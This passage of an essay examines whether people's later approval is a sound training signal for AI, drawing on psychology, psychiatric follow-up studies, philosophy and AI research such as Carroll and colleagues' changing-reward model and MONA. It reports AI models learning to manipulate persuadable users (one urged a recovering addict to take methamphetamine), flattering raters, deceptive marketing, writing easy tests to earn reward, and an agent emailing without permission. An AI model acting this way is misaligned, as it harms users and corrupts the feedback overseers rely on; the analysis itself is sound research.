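so this is good advice for someone who can absorb the loss. But suppose that travellers who get stranded decide the assistant should have seen it coming, and rate the advice as if they had lost $2,500. The average falls to −$25, and an assistant trained on these ratings would stop recommending the flight. If stranded travellers instead found the missed connection less foreseeable than it was, as the people in the study of older and younger adults might have, they would be too lenient with careless advice.

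### Peaks and endings

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* (2025) describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues in which people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still found painful, though less so. When they had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one.

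The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, which holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In a simple version,

remembered pain = (peak + end) / 2

Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 6. Adding up the pain second by second gives 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. But the formula for remembered pain doesn't include duration, and it gives 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one.

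Kahneman and Barbara Fredrickson found a similar pattern in 1993 with short, plotless films. As *From Experience to Memory* explains, viewers moved a slider as they watched to show how they felt, and the peak and end of these ratings best predicted how they rated the whole film afterwards.

The rule seems to hold best for short, intense episodes that people judge soon afterwards. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, when people start to rely more on what they know about such events in general. That isn't necessarily an improvement, since someone may remember a miserable holiday fondly because holidays are supposed to be fun. The same review cites research in three national samples, where the average of people's feelings, weighted by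 how long each lasted, best predicted how they judged a whole day, and they largely ignored how the day ended.

Doctors could use the rule to make patients remember a procedure as less bad by adding a milder stretch at the end. This would increase both the patient's later approval and the total pain. An AI trained on later ratings could learn something similar, such as ending three hours of failed computer repairs with a small success and a cheerful message. This is an inference, since these experiments didn't involve AI. The risk is greater for ratings collected the same day than for those collected two months later.

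### Defending a choice they didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in 3 of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and that 70 percent still went unnoticed after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

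This effect, choice blindness, has replicated well. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore noticed 16.9 percent of swaps on a computer, close to the 13 percent in the original study. Their liking for the face they thought they had chosen also increased, but only for minutes. People were more likely to notice a swap if they had been sure of their choice or had already caught an earlier swap.

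People may also know more than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) finds signs, including changes in pupil size, that people detect some of the swaps they don't mention. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale, and later altered three of each person's ratings by three points. People missed about 41 percent of the alterations. But when the researchers said they had changed some ratings and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating in only 3 percent of cases.

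An AI agent could cause this sort of mistake by misdescribing the original request when it reports back on its work. If it says "I booked the cheapest flight, as you wanted," a traveller who had asked for the shortest one may accept the description and explain why price matters. A later survey should therefore show people their original request. Sagana and colleagues' result suggests that many would recognise the mismatch, at least while the memory is fresh.

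### Getting used to it

Patients often rate life with their condition higher than members of the public do when they imagine having it. This matters because health services compare treatments on a scale where 1 is a year in full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Suppose the public values a year with some condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8. Curing the condition is then worth 0.4 a year by the public's figures but only 0.2 by the patients'. Keeping a patient alive with it for ten more years is worth 6 by the public's figures and 8 by the patients'. Using patients' ratings therefore strengthens the case for extending their lives and weakens the case for curing them.

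Researchers have long disagreed about whose ratings to use. *Whom should we ask?* reviews 82 articles and sorts their arguments into 16 themes that favour patients' values and 19 that favour the public's. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that the debate conflates who gives the rating with whether they rate their own health or an imaginary state. Standard practice is to have the public value imaginary states. Having patients value their own health is harder because a typical study covers one illness and can't provide values for the others.

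Those who favour patients' ratings can argue that patients know more about their condition than the public does. People imagining life in a wheelchair may think only about the wheelchair and forget the rest of the day. But a patient who has stopped hoping for a night without pain may also report being fairly satisfied, and this would not seem to make the pain any less bad. Patients may also use the scale differently, so that "8 out of 10" comes to mean 8 for someone in their position.

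Asking different questions can at least expose that third problem. If someone rates their life 8 out of 10 but would swap ten years of it for six in full health, they are probably using the scale generously. Separating better knowledge from lower expectations is much harder. People who have recovered have experienced both illness and health, but they have to judge the illness from memory, which can be unreliable.

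Adaptation is a worry for AI because it could make good and bad advice look alike. Suppose a person's rating would be 8 out of 10 in the first month of one job and 5 in the first month of another. If adapting to either job would shrink the gap to half a point after two years, a rating taken then would hardly show which advice was better. Whether to judge the advice by the early gap or the late one depends on why the gap shrank.

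### Patients treated against their will

Psychiatry offers the closest real test of later endorsement, because psychiatrists sometimes override what a person wants now, believing the person will later agree. In 1975 Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law and medicine at Harvard, proposed what became known as the "thank you" theory. Peele (1976), in *Mental Health and Law*, summarises its test as whether a recovered patient would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will."

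Stone's own wording is closer to idealised endorsement. In a passage Robitscher quotes in another review, Stone asks whether a "reasonable man" that ill would give up some freedom in that particular hospital for treatment with known results. He also requires a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal that the patient wasn't competent to make, and a decent hospital. So if few patients were thankful afterwards, that wouldn't necessarily refute Stone, because the hospitals might not have met his conditions.

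Several teams have asked psychiatric patients what they thought afterwards. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999) followed voluntary and involuntary patients from two American hospitals. For *Civil Commitment* (1990), Edelsohn and Hiday telephoned people in North Carolina who had been through commitment hearings, including some the court had released. In *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues studied involuntary patients in 11 European countries. For *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu interviewed patients at two South African hospitals.

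| Patients | When asked | Number answering | Said admission was right or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, those who first denied needing hospital | Weeks after discharge | 64 | 52% |
| North Carolina | Six months after hearing | 187 | 54% |
| 11 European countries | Three months after admission | 1,497 | 63% |
| South Africa | At discharge | 131 | 62% |

In the American study, 33 people went from denying that they needed hospital to accepting it, while only 9 went the other way. Inconsistent answering alone doesn't explain this difference, because it should have produced about as many changes in each direction. But the 52 percent includes people who had entered hospital voluntarily. Among involuntary patients who had objected, the group that matters most for Stone's theory, 61 percent still thought they hadn't needed hospital.

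Edelsohn and Hiday relied on respondents' memories of their earlier views. About 35 percent recalled thinking at the time that they should be in hospital, compared with 54 percent who thought so now. If recalled beliefs drift towards present ones, as in the studies of hindsight bias, the real change may have been larger.

### The patients who didn't answer

Edelsohn and Hiday reached only 187 of the 587 people they tried to interview. In Europe, Priebe and colleagues identified 4,651 eligible patients, interviewed 2,326 at the start and got answers from 1,497 of them three months later. Of those who answered, 63 percent approved of the admission. That rate would fall to 41 percent if everyone who dropped out after the first interview disapproved, and rise to 76 percent if they all approved. Including the eligible patients who were never interviewed widens the range to 20–88 percent. The extremes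 are unlikely, and those who stayed resembled those who left in age, sex and diagnosis, but no one knows whether their opinions were also similar.

Dropouts also make it hard to tell whether approval grows with time. In the European study, approval rose from 55 percent at one month to 63 percent at three. The number of patients who approved hardly changed, from roughly 950 to 940, while the number who did not approve fell from about 780 to 550. Dropouts could therefore explain the whole rise, but they probably don't, because Bulgaria kept 93 percent of its participants and approval there still rose from 45 to 58 percent. Nearly half of those Bulgarian patients were still in hospital at three months, though, and may not have felt free to complain.

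Longer follow-ups are less encouraging. Of 396 patients interviewed in England a year after admission, 40 percent thought their admission had been justified. In a small Irish study, the share who called their admission necessary fell from 72 percent to 60 percent a year after discharge. Approval at three months also ranged from 46 percent in Sweden to 86 percent in Italy, and differences in the patients' recorded characteristics didn't explain the variation.

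Approval also depends on which patients count as fit to judge. At one London hospital, 29 of 35 patients who had regained the capacity to make the treatment decision said that doctors had made the right decisions for them, compared with 20 of 49 who hadn't regained it. Tests of capacity partly assess whether patients appreciate that they are ill and that treatment could help, so people who agree with their doctors may be more likely to pass. Giving more weight to the first group seems reasonable, but it could therefore favor agreement. A developer who counted only the ratings of "well-informed" users could introduce the same bias.

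### Needed, but not welcome

Patients can accept that an admission was necessary without being grateful for it. In Shozi and colleagues' study, 62 percent of patients said their stay had been necessary and 58 percent felt relieved about the admission, but only 37 percent were pleased and 41 percent were angry. In the American study, patients felt just as coerced weeks after discharge as they had at admission, even though many had changed their minds about needing hospital. A better mood probably doesn't explain that change, since it should have softened their other complaints too.

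How staff treated people also seems to matter. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, found that 57.7 percent of patients who had received forced medication later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 percent of those who had not. Doctors may have forced medication on patients who were already more opposed to treatment, so the medication may not have caused the difference.

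Interviews suggest why asking only whether admission was right can mislead. Katsakou and her colleagues describe ambivalent patients who believed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. Such a patient could reasonably answer yes or no. The students whose AI agent emailed a professor without asking had a similar complaint.

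Later approval seems to carry some information about results. *Endorsement of personal benefit of outpatient commitment* (2003) looked at people under court orders to accept treatment while living at home. Most didn't say afterwards that they had benefited, but those who had done well were about twice as likely to say so. The study found little support for using gratitude to decide whether an order should continue. Whether later approval could justify imposing such an order is a separate moral question.

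### What a better survey could fix

A developer collecting hindsight ratings could avoid several of these errors with little effort. Besides reminding people what they expected and asked for, it could ask separately whether the outcome was good, whether the advice was sensible given what anyone knew at the time, and whether the agent should have acted without permission. Asking once after a day and again after two months would reduce the influence of a pleasant ending. The developer should also follow up with people who don't reply, and report how much the results could change if those people disagreed with everyone else.

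Other errors are harder to remove because they come from having lived through the outcome. The stranded traveller can't forget that the connection failed. Someone who hasn't seen the result could judge the advice more fairly, but that would no longer be a hindsight rating. The person who moved to a new city can compare their year there only with a memory of the old city and a guess about how life would have gone if they had stayed. Their adaptation is also part of what happened to them, and no wording of the question will recover the view of someone who moved but never got used to it.

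Asking people how they feel throughout an experience would avoid much of the trouble with memory. But this goes back to relying on immediate ratings, and someone has to decide how to combine them. In the cold-water experiment, adding them up favours the shorter trial, but most people who went through both chose the longer one.

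## Does approval count when the act itself produced it?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than pushing her to eat vegetables. A few months later she eats fast food most nights, feels no guilt, and says the assistant has been a great help. She remembers her original request, and her praise is sincere.

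*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a story like this to ask whether an aligned assistant should serve Alice's views as they were before or after the assistant influenced them. A better survey wouldn't settle the question, because the problem is that the assistant changed her views, not that she reports them inaccurately.

### A model in which preferences can change

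In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI's actions move the world from one state to the next, and a single fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring change as well. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Let θ be the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge things. An action a, taken in world state s, leads to a new world state and a new cognitive state with probability

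T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The same person can score the same step differently in different cognitive states, so someone has to decide which scores count before an AI can maximise them.

One option is final reward, which has the person at the end score the whole history. Over H steps, the AI maximises the expected value of

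R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ_H(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

where θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the last step. This is hindsight endorsement in its purest form. The usual argument for it is that people's judgement tends to improve with time.

Carroll and colleagues explore this question with an example about a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it.

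| | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose there is only one step. If the AI does nothing, Bob's views stay the same and he scores the step at 10. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he comes to believe them and scores the step at 100. Final reward counts only the score Bob gives at the end, so the AI does better by converting him, even though he would have scored that action −100 beforehand. Over H steps, the gap widens to 100H against 10H.

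Carroll and colleagues' "real-time reward" scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, which delays the problem slightly. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, converting Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, but over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states. If a lasting change raises the person's average score, even slightly, making the change is the best policy over a long enough period, because the initial loss matters less and less.

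An AI can even gain by making people more generous raters. Suppose Bob at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced would score them at 25 and 20. He prefers inaction by five points both before and after, yet over one step final reward gives the AI 5 for inaction and 20 for influence. Carroll and colleagues use these numbers to criticize real-time reward, but final reward has the same flaw, because both add up scores from different versions of a person as if they were on the same scale.

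### Whose scores should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious failure in each. The third column assumes that Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does with Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Ignores everyone the person used to be |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him, given three steps or more | Rewards moving people into states where they score higher |
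| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | Leaves him alone | May rule out nearly everything useful |
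| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Under initial reward, the AI acts on the preferences Bob had when it learned them, so his natural self can refuse to be turned into a conspiracy theorist. But if Bob is already one at that point, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers by chance. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he wants to stay as he is.

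Optimizing for initial reward can also push someone away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it once he is one. An AI that serves his initial preferences talks him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores every further step at −10. Using the preferences he would have had without the AI makes no difference, because he would never have tried poetry on his own and so would have kept the ambition.

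A myopic reward, which counts only immediate effects, removes the incentive for long-term manipulation but still favors clickbait, which people click on now and resent later. A privileged reward, which judges outcomes by the preferences of one chosen version of the person, avoids this problem if someone chooses the right version. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, with the added difficulty that the person may never be able to become the idealized version whose preferences it uses.

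ParetoUD is their own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that qualify, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook prefers cooking and the Taylor who becomes a teacher prefers teaching, but both of them and the undecided Taylor think either career is better than staying stuck, so the AI may encourage either one. But if one possible Alice has given up on healthy eating and would rather have been left alone, her objection alone stops the AI from helping today's Alice with her diet.

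Carroll and colleagues then apply Bob's numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100 now but would score at 100 once she felt energetic. An AI that maximizes final reward would get Diana to exercise, but it would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. One that maximizes initial reward would leave both of them alone. Any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. Someone who thinks that Diana's later approval counts and Bob's doesn't must be relying on something the scores leave out, such as how the change happened or whether the person's new beliefs are true.

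### Why hindsight simulation doesn't solve this

Liang and colleagues assume that the shopper's preferences stay the same, so RLHS keeps a chatbot from raising false hopes about a television but not from changing what the shopper wants from one. How much this matters depends on who gives the later rating. In the simulated shop, the customer's requirement is fixed in advance, so the judge should still want 8K at the end. The experiment therefore resembles initial reward, and an assistant trained this way might keep pursuing 8K for someone who had good reasons to stop caring about it. Real people who rate advice months later will use the values they have by then, which is final reward. If the chatbot has talked a shopper out of caring about 8K, the shopper can know exactly what they own and still give the advice top marks.

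Waiting longer gives hidden faults time to appear, but it also gives an AI more time to benefit from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive to influence people. YouTube looked into longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but in Bob's case a longer horizon makes conversion worthwhile under real-time reward.

Ordinary RLHF has a version of the same problem. A rater reads a whole answer and then judges it in the frame of mind the answer has produced. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, though they admit the comparison is a stretch because it treats every word or word fragment as a separate step. If each reply is a single step, RLHF is closer to myopic reward. In both cases, a model can earn a higher reward by flattering the rater.

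### Experiments on training with user feedback

Bob's scores are invented, so they show what an AI would gain from influence but not whether real training would lead it to use that influence. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues tested this in a study presented in 2025. They trained small language models on approval from simulated users who wanted therapy, help with bookings, advice on personal decisions or answers about politics. The models learned to tell users whatever would win a good rating, even when it was harmful. One encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

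When only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while mostly treating the others normally, so an audit of typical conversations could easily miss the problem. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations during training helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation that the filter didn't catch.

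Batu El and James Zou found a similar pattern in 2025 when they trained models to compete for simulated audiences. In their sales task, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Models that competed for votes or social media attention produced more disinformation, even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

Both studies give good evidence that training an AI on approval leads it to find weaknesses in whoever is approving. They are weaker evidence about lasting changes in values, since the researchers decided in advance how persuadable their simulated people would be, and much of the harm came from falsehoods. Experiments by Myra Cheng and her colleagues, also from 2025, involved more than 1,500 real people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other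 person. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again. So the same conversation changed people's view of their own conduct and raised their approval of the adviser, which is the combination required for final reward to go wrong. However, the AI in these experiments wasn't learning from the participants, and a new opinion about one quarrel is much less than a change in values.

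Evidence from 2026 is mostly observational. For example, users gave above-average approval to conversations with Claude that had left them with false beliefs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people's wishes towards its own objectives and then serves those wishes. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it identifies a real drawback of personalisation, because a model that knows which arguments work on Alice can change her more easily as well as serve her better.

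### "I'll be glad I did it"

People use their own predicted approval to make decisions all the time. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realised that if she worked she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. Spelled out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

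1. If I make this choice, I will later be glad that I did. My gladness will be reasonable and won't come from misleading evidence.
2. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something later, when I am no worse placed to judge it, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

The conditions in premise 1 rule out the crudest cases. Harman imagines a drug that would make her delighted with a series of terrible decisions. She would be glad she took it, but her gladness would be unreasonable. Bob's gladness might fail the conditions for the same reason, or because it rests on false evidence.

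Harman rejects premise 2, which she calls Reflection for Desires, because what it is reasonable to prefer can change as a person's attachments change. The premise resembles a plausible rule about beliefs. If I know that tomorrow, with better evidence, I will reasonably believe that a bridge is unsafe, I should believe it today. This rule is plausible because beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days.

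Harman's main example is a couple deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would give him some hearing. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up happy, with friendships and a character shaped partly by his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish that he had become someone very different. Their later preference is reasonable because they love that particular adult. They can't yet love him in that way as a baby, so the preference gives them no reason to refuse the implant now. Harman also thinks that refusing would be worse for the child. Many deaf people disagree, but the objection to premise 2 doesn't depend on that claim.

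The parents would probably be just as glad if they chose the implant, so the reasoning supports both options. Comparing how glad they would be in each case doesn't help. Harman describes Mary, who has four children, is only just coping, and knows that a fifth would make life considerably worse for all of them. If she has the child, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will only be mildly satisfied that she was prudent. An AI that maximised the strength of later approval would steer people towards whatever they would become most attached to.

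Harman still thinks the reasoning about her paper is good. The paper will be better if she works on it, which explains both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is a sign that the choice is right, but it doesn't make the choice right. Likewise, the missing 8K explains both the shopper's one-star rating and why the advice was bad. Alice's approval, by contrast, comes from the assistant's reassurance, and she might have given it whether or not her diet was harming her.

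### Consent after the fact

Some philosophers argue that later approval can justify interfering with a person, and is not only evidence that the interference was good for them. Rosemary Carter defended subsequent consent as a justification for paternalism in 1977, and the "thank you" theory in psychiatry rests on a similar idea. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) quotes Gerald Dworkin's view that a parent who overrules a child is wagering that the child will eventually see the wisdom of it.

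The standard objection is that consent can be manufactured. Howard takes an example from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient shock treatment that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards she sincerely endorses both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist's reasoning is circular if he justifies the treatment by her later gladness and explains that gladness by the treatment.

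Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. Every value has some cause, and parents constantly shape their children's values without asking permission. A woman whose parents made her learn the piano may approve because of the lessons, but she can also point to the music she plays, a reason that someone who never had lessons can understand. That reason doesn't depend on her parents having forced her. If the psychiatrist's patient had similar reasons, her approval would count for more than Rawls allows.

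Having reasons for approval isn't enough to make it count, though. Howard retells a story about an old circus clown who spoke fondly of his father for breaking his legs in childhood to give him a comical walk. The clown had reasons to be grateful, including a long career he loved. His father could have predicted this gratitude, but breaking his legs would still have been wrong. Howard explains the case using Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences, which people form without realising it to fit a reduced set of options. The clown may truly value his walk, or he may have made the best of the only life left to him, and we couldn't tell which from his approval alone.

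People can also welcome a result without endorsing the decision behind it. Howard imagines a parent who bets a child's small college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the bet was indefensible. With a single satisfaction rating, the child's happiness would count as approval of the bet.

### Telling a good change from a manufactured one

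Howard objects that Harman's conditions are too strict for everyday decisions. Harman discounts gladness that comes from loving someone as they turned out, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Howard points out that this could rule out piano lessons and camping trips, which also shape who a child becomes. She proposes that the decision-maker instead consider how the person would feel in every relevant future, including those where the decision went the other way.

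Considering what a person would endorse both with and without the act is a clear improvement when both verdicts favour the same choice. For example, a child might be glad of piano lessons if she took them, and wish she had been made to learn if she didn't. Harman discusses a similar principle. None of her cases refutes it, but she leaves open whether someone could reasonably come to regret the right choice.

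When each future self approves of its own past, comparing their approval doesn't show which past is better. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad the AI converted him, and Bob in his natural state is glad it didn't. Diana's two selves disagree in the same way. Under ParetoUD, the AI does nothing when the selves disagree, which is safe for Bob but means Diana doesn't exercise.

A developer could at least survey both people who followed the advice and people who turned it down, and have each group judge both options. An ordinary hindsight survey asks only those who followed it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on others' reports. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. Hearing from people without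 children would balance this a little, although people who choose parenthood probably differ from those who don't.

Other checks concern how the change happened. The simplest is to ask people beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept. Alice effectively answered this when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such wishes, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes but not changes from one reward function to another. Another check is to tell Alice that her assistant learned to soothe her because doing so raised her satisfaction, and then ask whether she still approves. If she felt tricked, her earlier approval would count for much less.

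Neither check is decisive. Asking beforehand gives the present self a veto, and tired Diana would use it. Disclosure wouldn't work on Bob, who might thank the AI for opening his eyes. But his case is still easier to judge because conspiracy theories make factual claims that other people can investigate. The hardest cases involve no falsehood. Harman describes someone who likes her own laziness and her habit of challenging authority, and who knows that joining the army reserves would make her tough, respectful and pleased with the change. An AI could talk her into it while telling her only the truth and disclosing everything it did. I don't think her later approval would show that the advice was right, but it is hard to name a test it would fail.

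### Approval in advance

A different response is to stop rewarding the AI for anything that happens after it acts. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and their colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action at time t includes what follows:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

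With MONA, it is

r_t + A(s_t, a_t)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how good the action looks as part of a longer plan. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like. But the AI earns nothing from later rewards, so training doesn't teach it to set up those rewards in ways the overseer wouldn't approve of.

In one experiment on MONA, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, because these led to more reward in the second step. With MONA, a second language model acted as overseer, and the reward for writing tests depended on its judgment of them, not on whether the code later passed. The first model therefore had no reason to make the tests easy.

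Applying MONA to human preferences is an inference, since these experiments didn't involve changing anyone's values. MONA would probably have helped Alice. An overseer who knew about her request and saw a message designed to calm her worries about fast food would presumably reject it, and her later contentment couldn't make up for the lost approval. Bob would also be safe if the overseer wasn't already a conspiracy theorist.

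MONA gives up hindsight, because the overseer has to predict how the advice will turn out. RLHS was designed so that raters wouldn't have to do this. An overseer who can't check whether the television is 8K may approve a false claim, just as the shopper did. MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, including some that the person would later have been right to appreciate. And it doesn't protect against influence within a single step, such as a message that persuades the overseer to approve of it.

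Approval in advance also reflects the overseer's present values. If Alice approves each message herself, each one may leave her slightly more relaxed when she judges the next, and her values could drift a long way without the AI planning it. An independent overseer would drift less, but would be deciding what sort of person Alice should become.

Training the overseer's approval on later ratings would recover some hindsight, but it could also bring the original incentive back. Carroll and colleagues show how this happens in recommender systems that pick one video at a time according to how long they predict the viewer will stay. No single choice involves planning, but if engineers keep retraining the predictions on the system's own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up behaving as if it had planned for the whole session. An overseer who automatically raised approval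 for whatever earned high ratings a month later would have much the same effect.

A human overseer could instead examine why the later ratings rose or fell before changing what they approve. If shoppers are unhappy because the television wasn't 8K, the overseer can start checking claims about resolution. If they are happy because they have stopped caring about resolution, the overseer can look at what the assistant has been telling them. This is slower than feeding the ratings straight into training, and it works only if the overseer can distinguish shoppers who got what they wanted from those who stopped caring about it.

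## What value do people say they place on future lives?

Unlike Alice, who can object to what her assistant did once somebody explains it to her, someone who will be born in 2090 can't object to anything yet. An AI meant to serve that person has to rely on other evidence, which could include the views of people alive now. Researchers have asked people how many later deaths are as bad as one death today, whether it is good for more people to exist, and how bad it would be if everyone died.

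### Saving lives now or later

Resources for the Future's *Discounting human lives* explains that US regulators routinely gave less weight to the future costs of safety rules, but not to the future lives the rules would save. To find out whether the public agreed with this practice, Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 2,600 Americans by telephone in 1990 and 1991 for *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994).

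People in the Maryland survey heard that pollution would kill 100 people this year and, in one version, 200 people 25 years from now. They then chose between two equally expensive programmes, one saving the 100 now and the other saving the 200 later, because the government could afford only one. If they rejected the later programme, the interviewer made it more attractive and asked again. If they chose it, the interviewer made it less attractive and asked again.

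If N lives saved in T years are worth the same to someone as one life saved today, the yearly discount rate is

r = ln(N) / T

The median respondent treated six lives in 25 years as equal to one life now, so the annual discount rate r is ln(6)/25, or about 7.2 percent. The rates in this table come from the same formula.

| Delay | Where asked | Later lives equal to one life now (median) | Yearly rate |
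|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | United States | 2.3 | 16.7% |
| 10 years | United States | 3 | 11.0% |
| 25 years | Maryland | 6 | 7.2% |
| 50 years | Washington, D.C. area | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland | 44 | 3.8% |

No single yearly discount rate fits these answers. If the number of lives people required grew sixfold with every 25 years of delay, they would require 6⁴, or 1,296, for a delay of a century, but the median was 44. People seem to distinguish sharply between the present and the near future, but much less between 50 years from now and 100.

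People also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Given a choice between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 in a century, 47 percent chose the 100. If another 4 percent of respondents had made the same choice, the median trade-off for that delay would have been above 70 future lives per present life instead of 44. At the other extreme, about 10 percent chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

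More people chose the later programme when it saved more lives, whereas the shoppers had valued 2,000 and 200,000 birds about equally. But people responded to the numbers only because the question was abstract. In earlier written trials, Cropper and colleagues had described real programmes, such as burning or burying hazardous waste, and people's dislike of incinerators outweighed everything else.

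### Doubt, technology or indifference

In the national and Washington surveys, respondents who always chose to save lives in the present rather than in the future explained why. In Washington, 31 percent of them said that technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15 percent said that the future is uncertain. Neither reason implies that a later life matters less. Another 32 percent said that one should live day by day, which may be closer to indifference toward future lives, though some could have said it just to end a difficult phone call.

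Suppose w is the weight a respondent gives to a later life compared with a present one, and p is the chance that the later programme will save someone who would otherwise have died. The respondent finds the programmes equally good when

N × p × w = 1

If N is 6, p × w must be 1/6. A respondent would give this answer if they cared equally about both groups but gave the later programme a one-in-six chance of working (w = 1, p = 1/6), or if they were certain it would work but cared a sixth as much about the people it saves (p = 1, w = 1/6). The question stated how many lives each programme would save in order to rule out doubt, but people evidently had doubts anyway.

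Self-interest explains less than one might expect. Forty percent of people in the national survey said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were no more likely than others to choose saving lives now. Older people did discount later lives more, as did people with children under 18 at home, whose annual discount rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher for delays of 25 years or more. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young, since in 25 years they will be adults who can look after themselves.

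### Asking in other ways

*Discounting Beyond Death* points out that later surveys of the same type haven't always supported these results. The most direct challenge came in 2003 from Shane Frederick, who gave 401 people different versions of the question. The weight they seemed to give future lives varied greatly with the version, and many versions showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Frederick argued that some versions bring considerations such as uncertainty to mind and others suppress them.

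Questions about money show how large such effects can be. Frederick and Daniel Read asked people what sum in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50. By the formula above, the first answer implies a rate of 15.4 percent and the second 2.3 percent.

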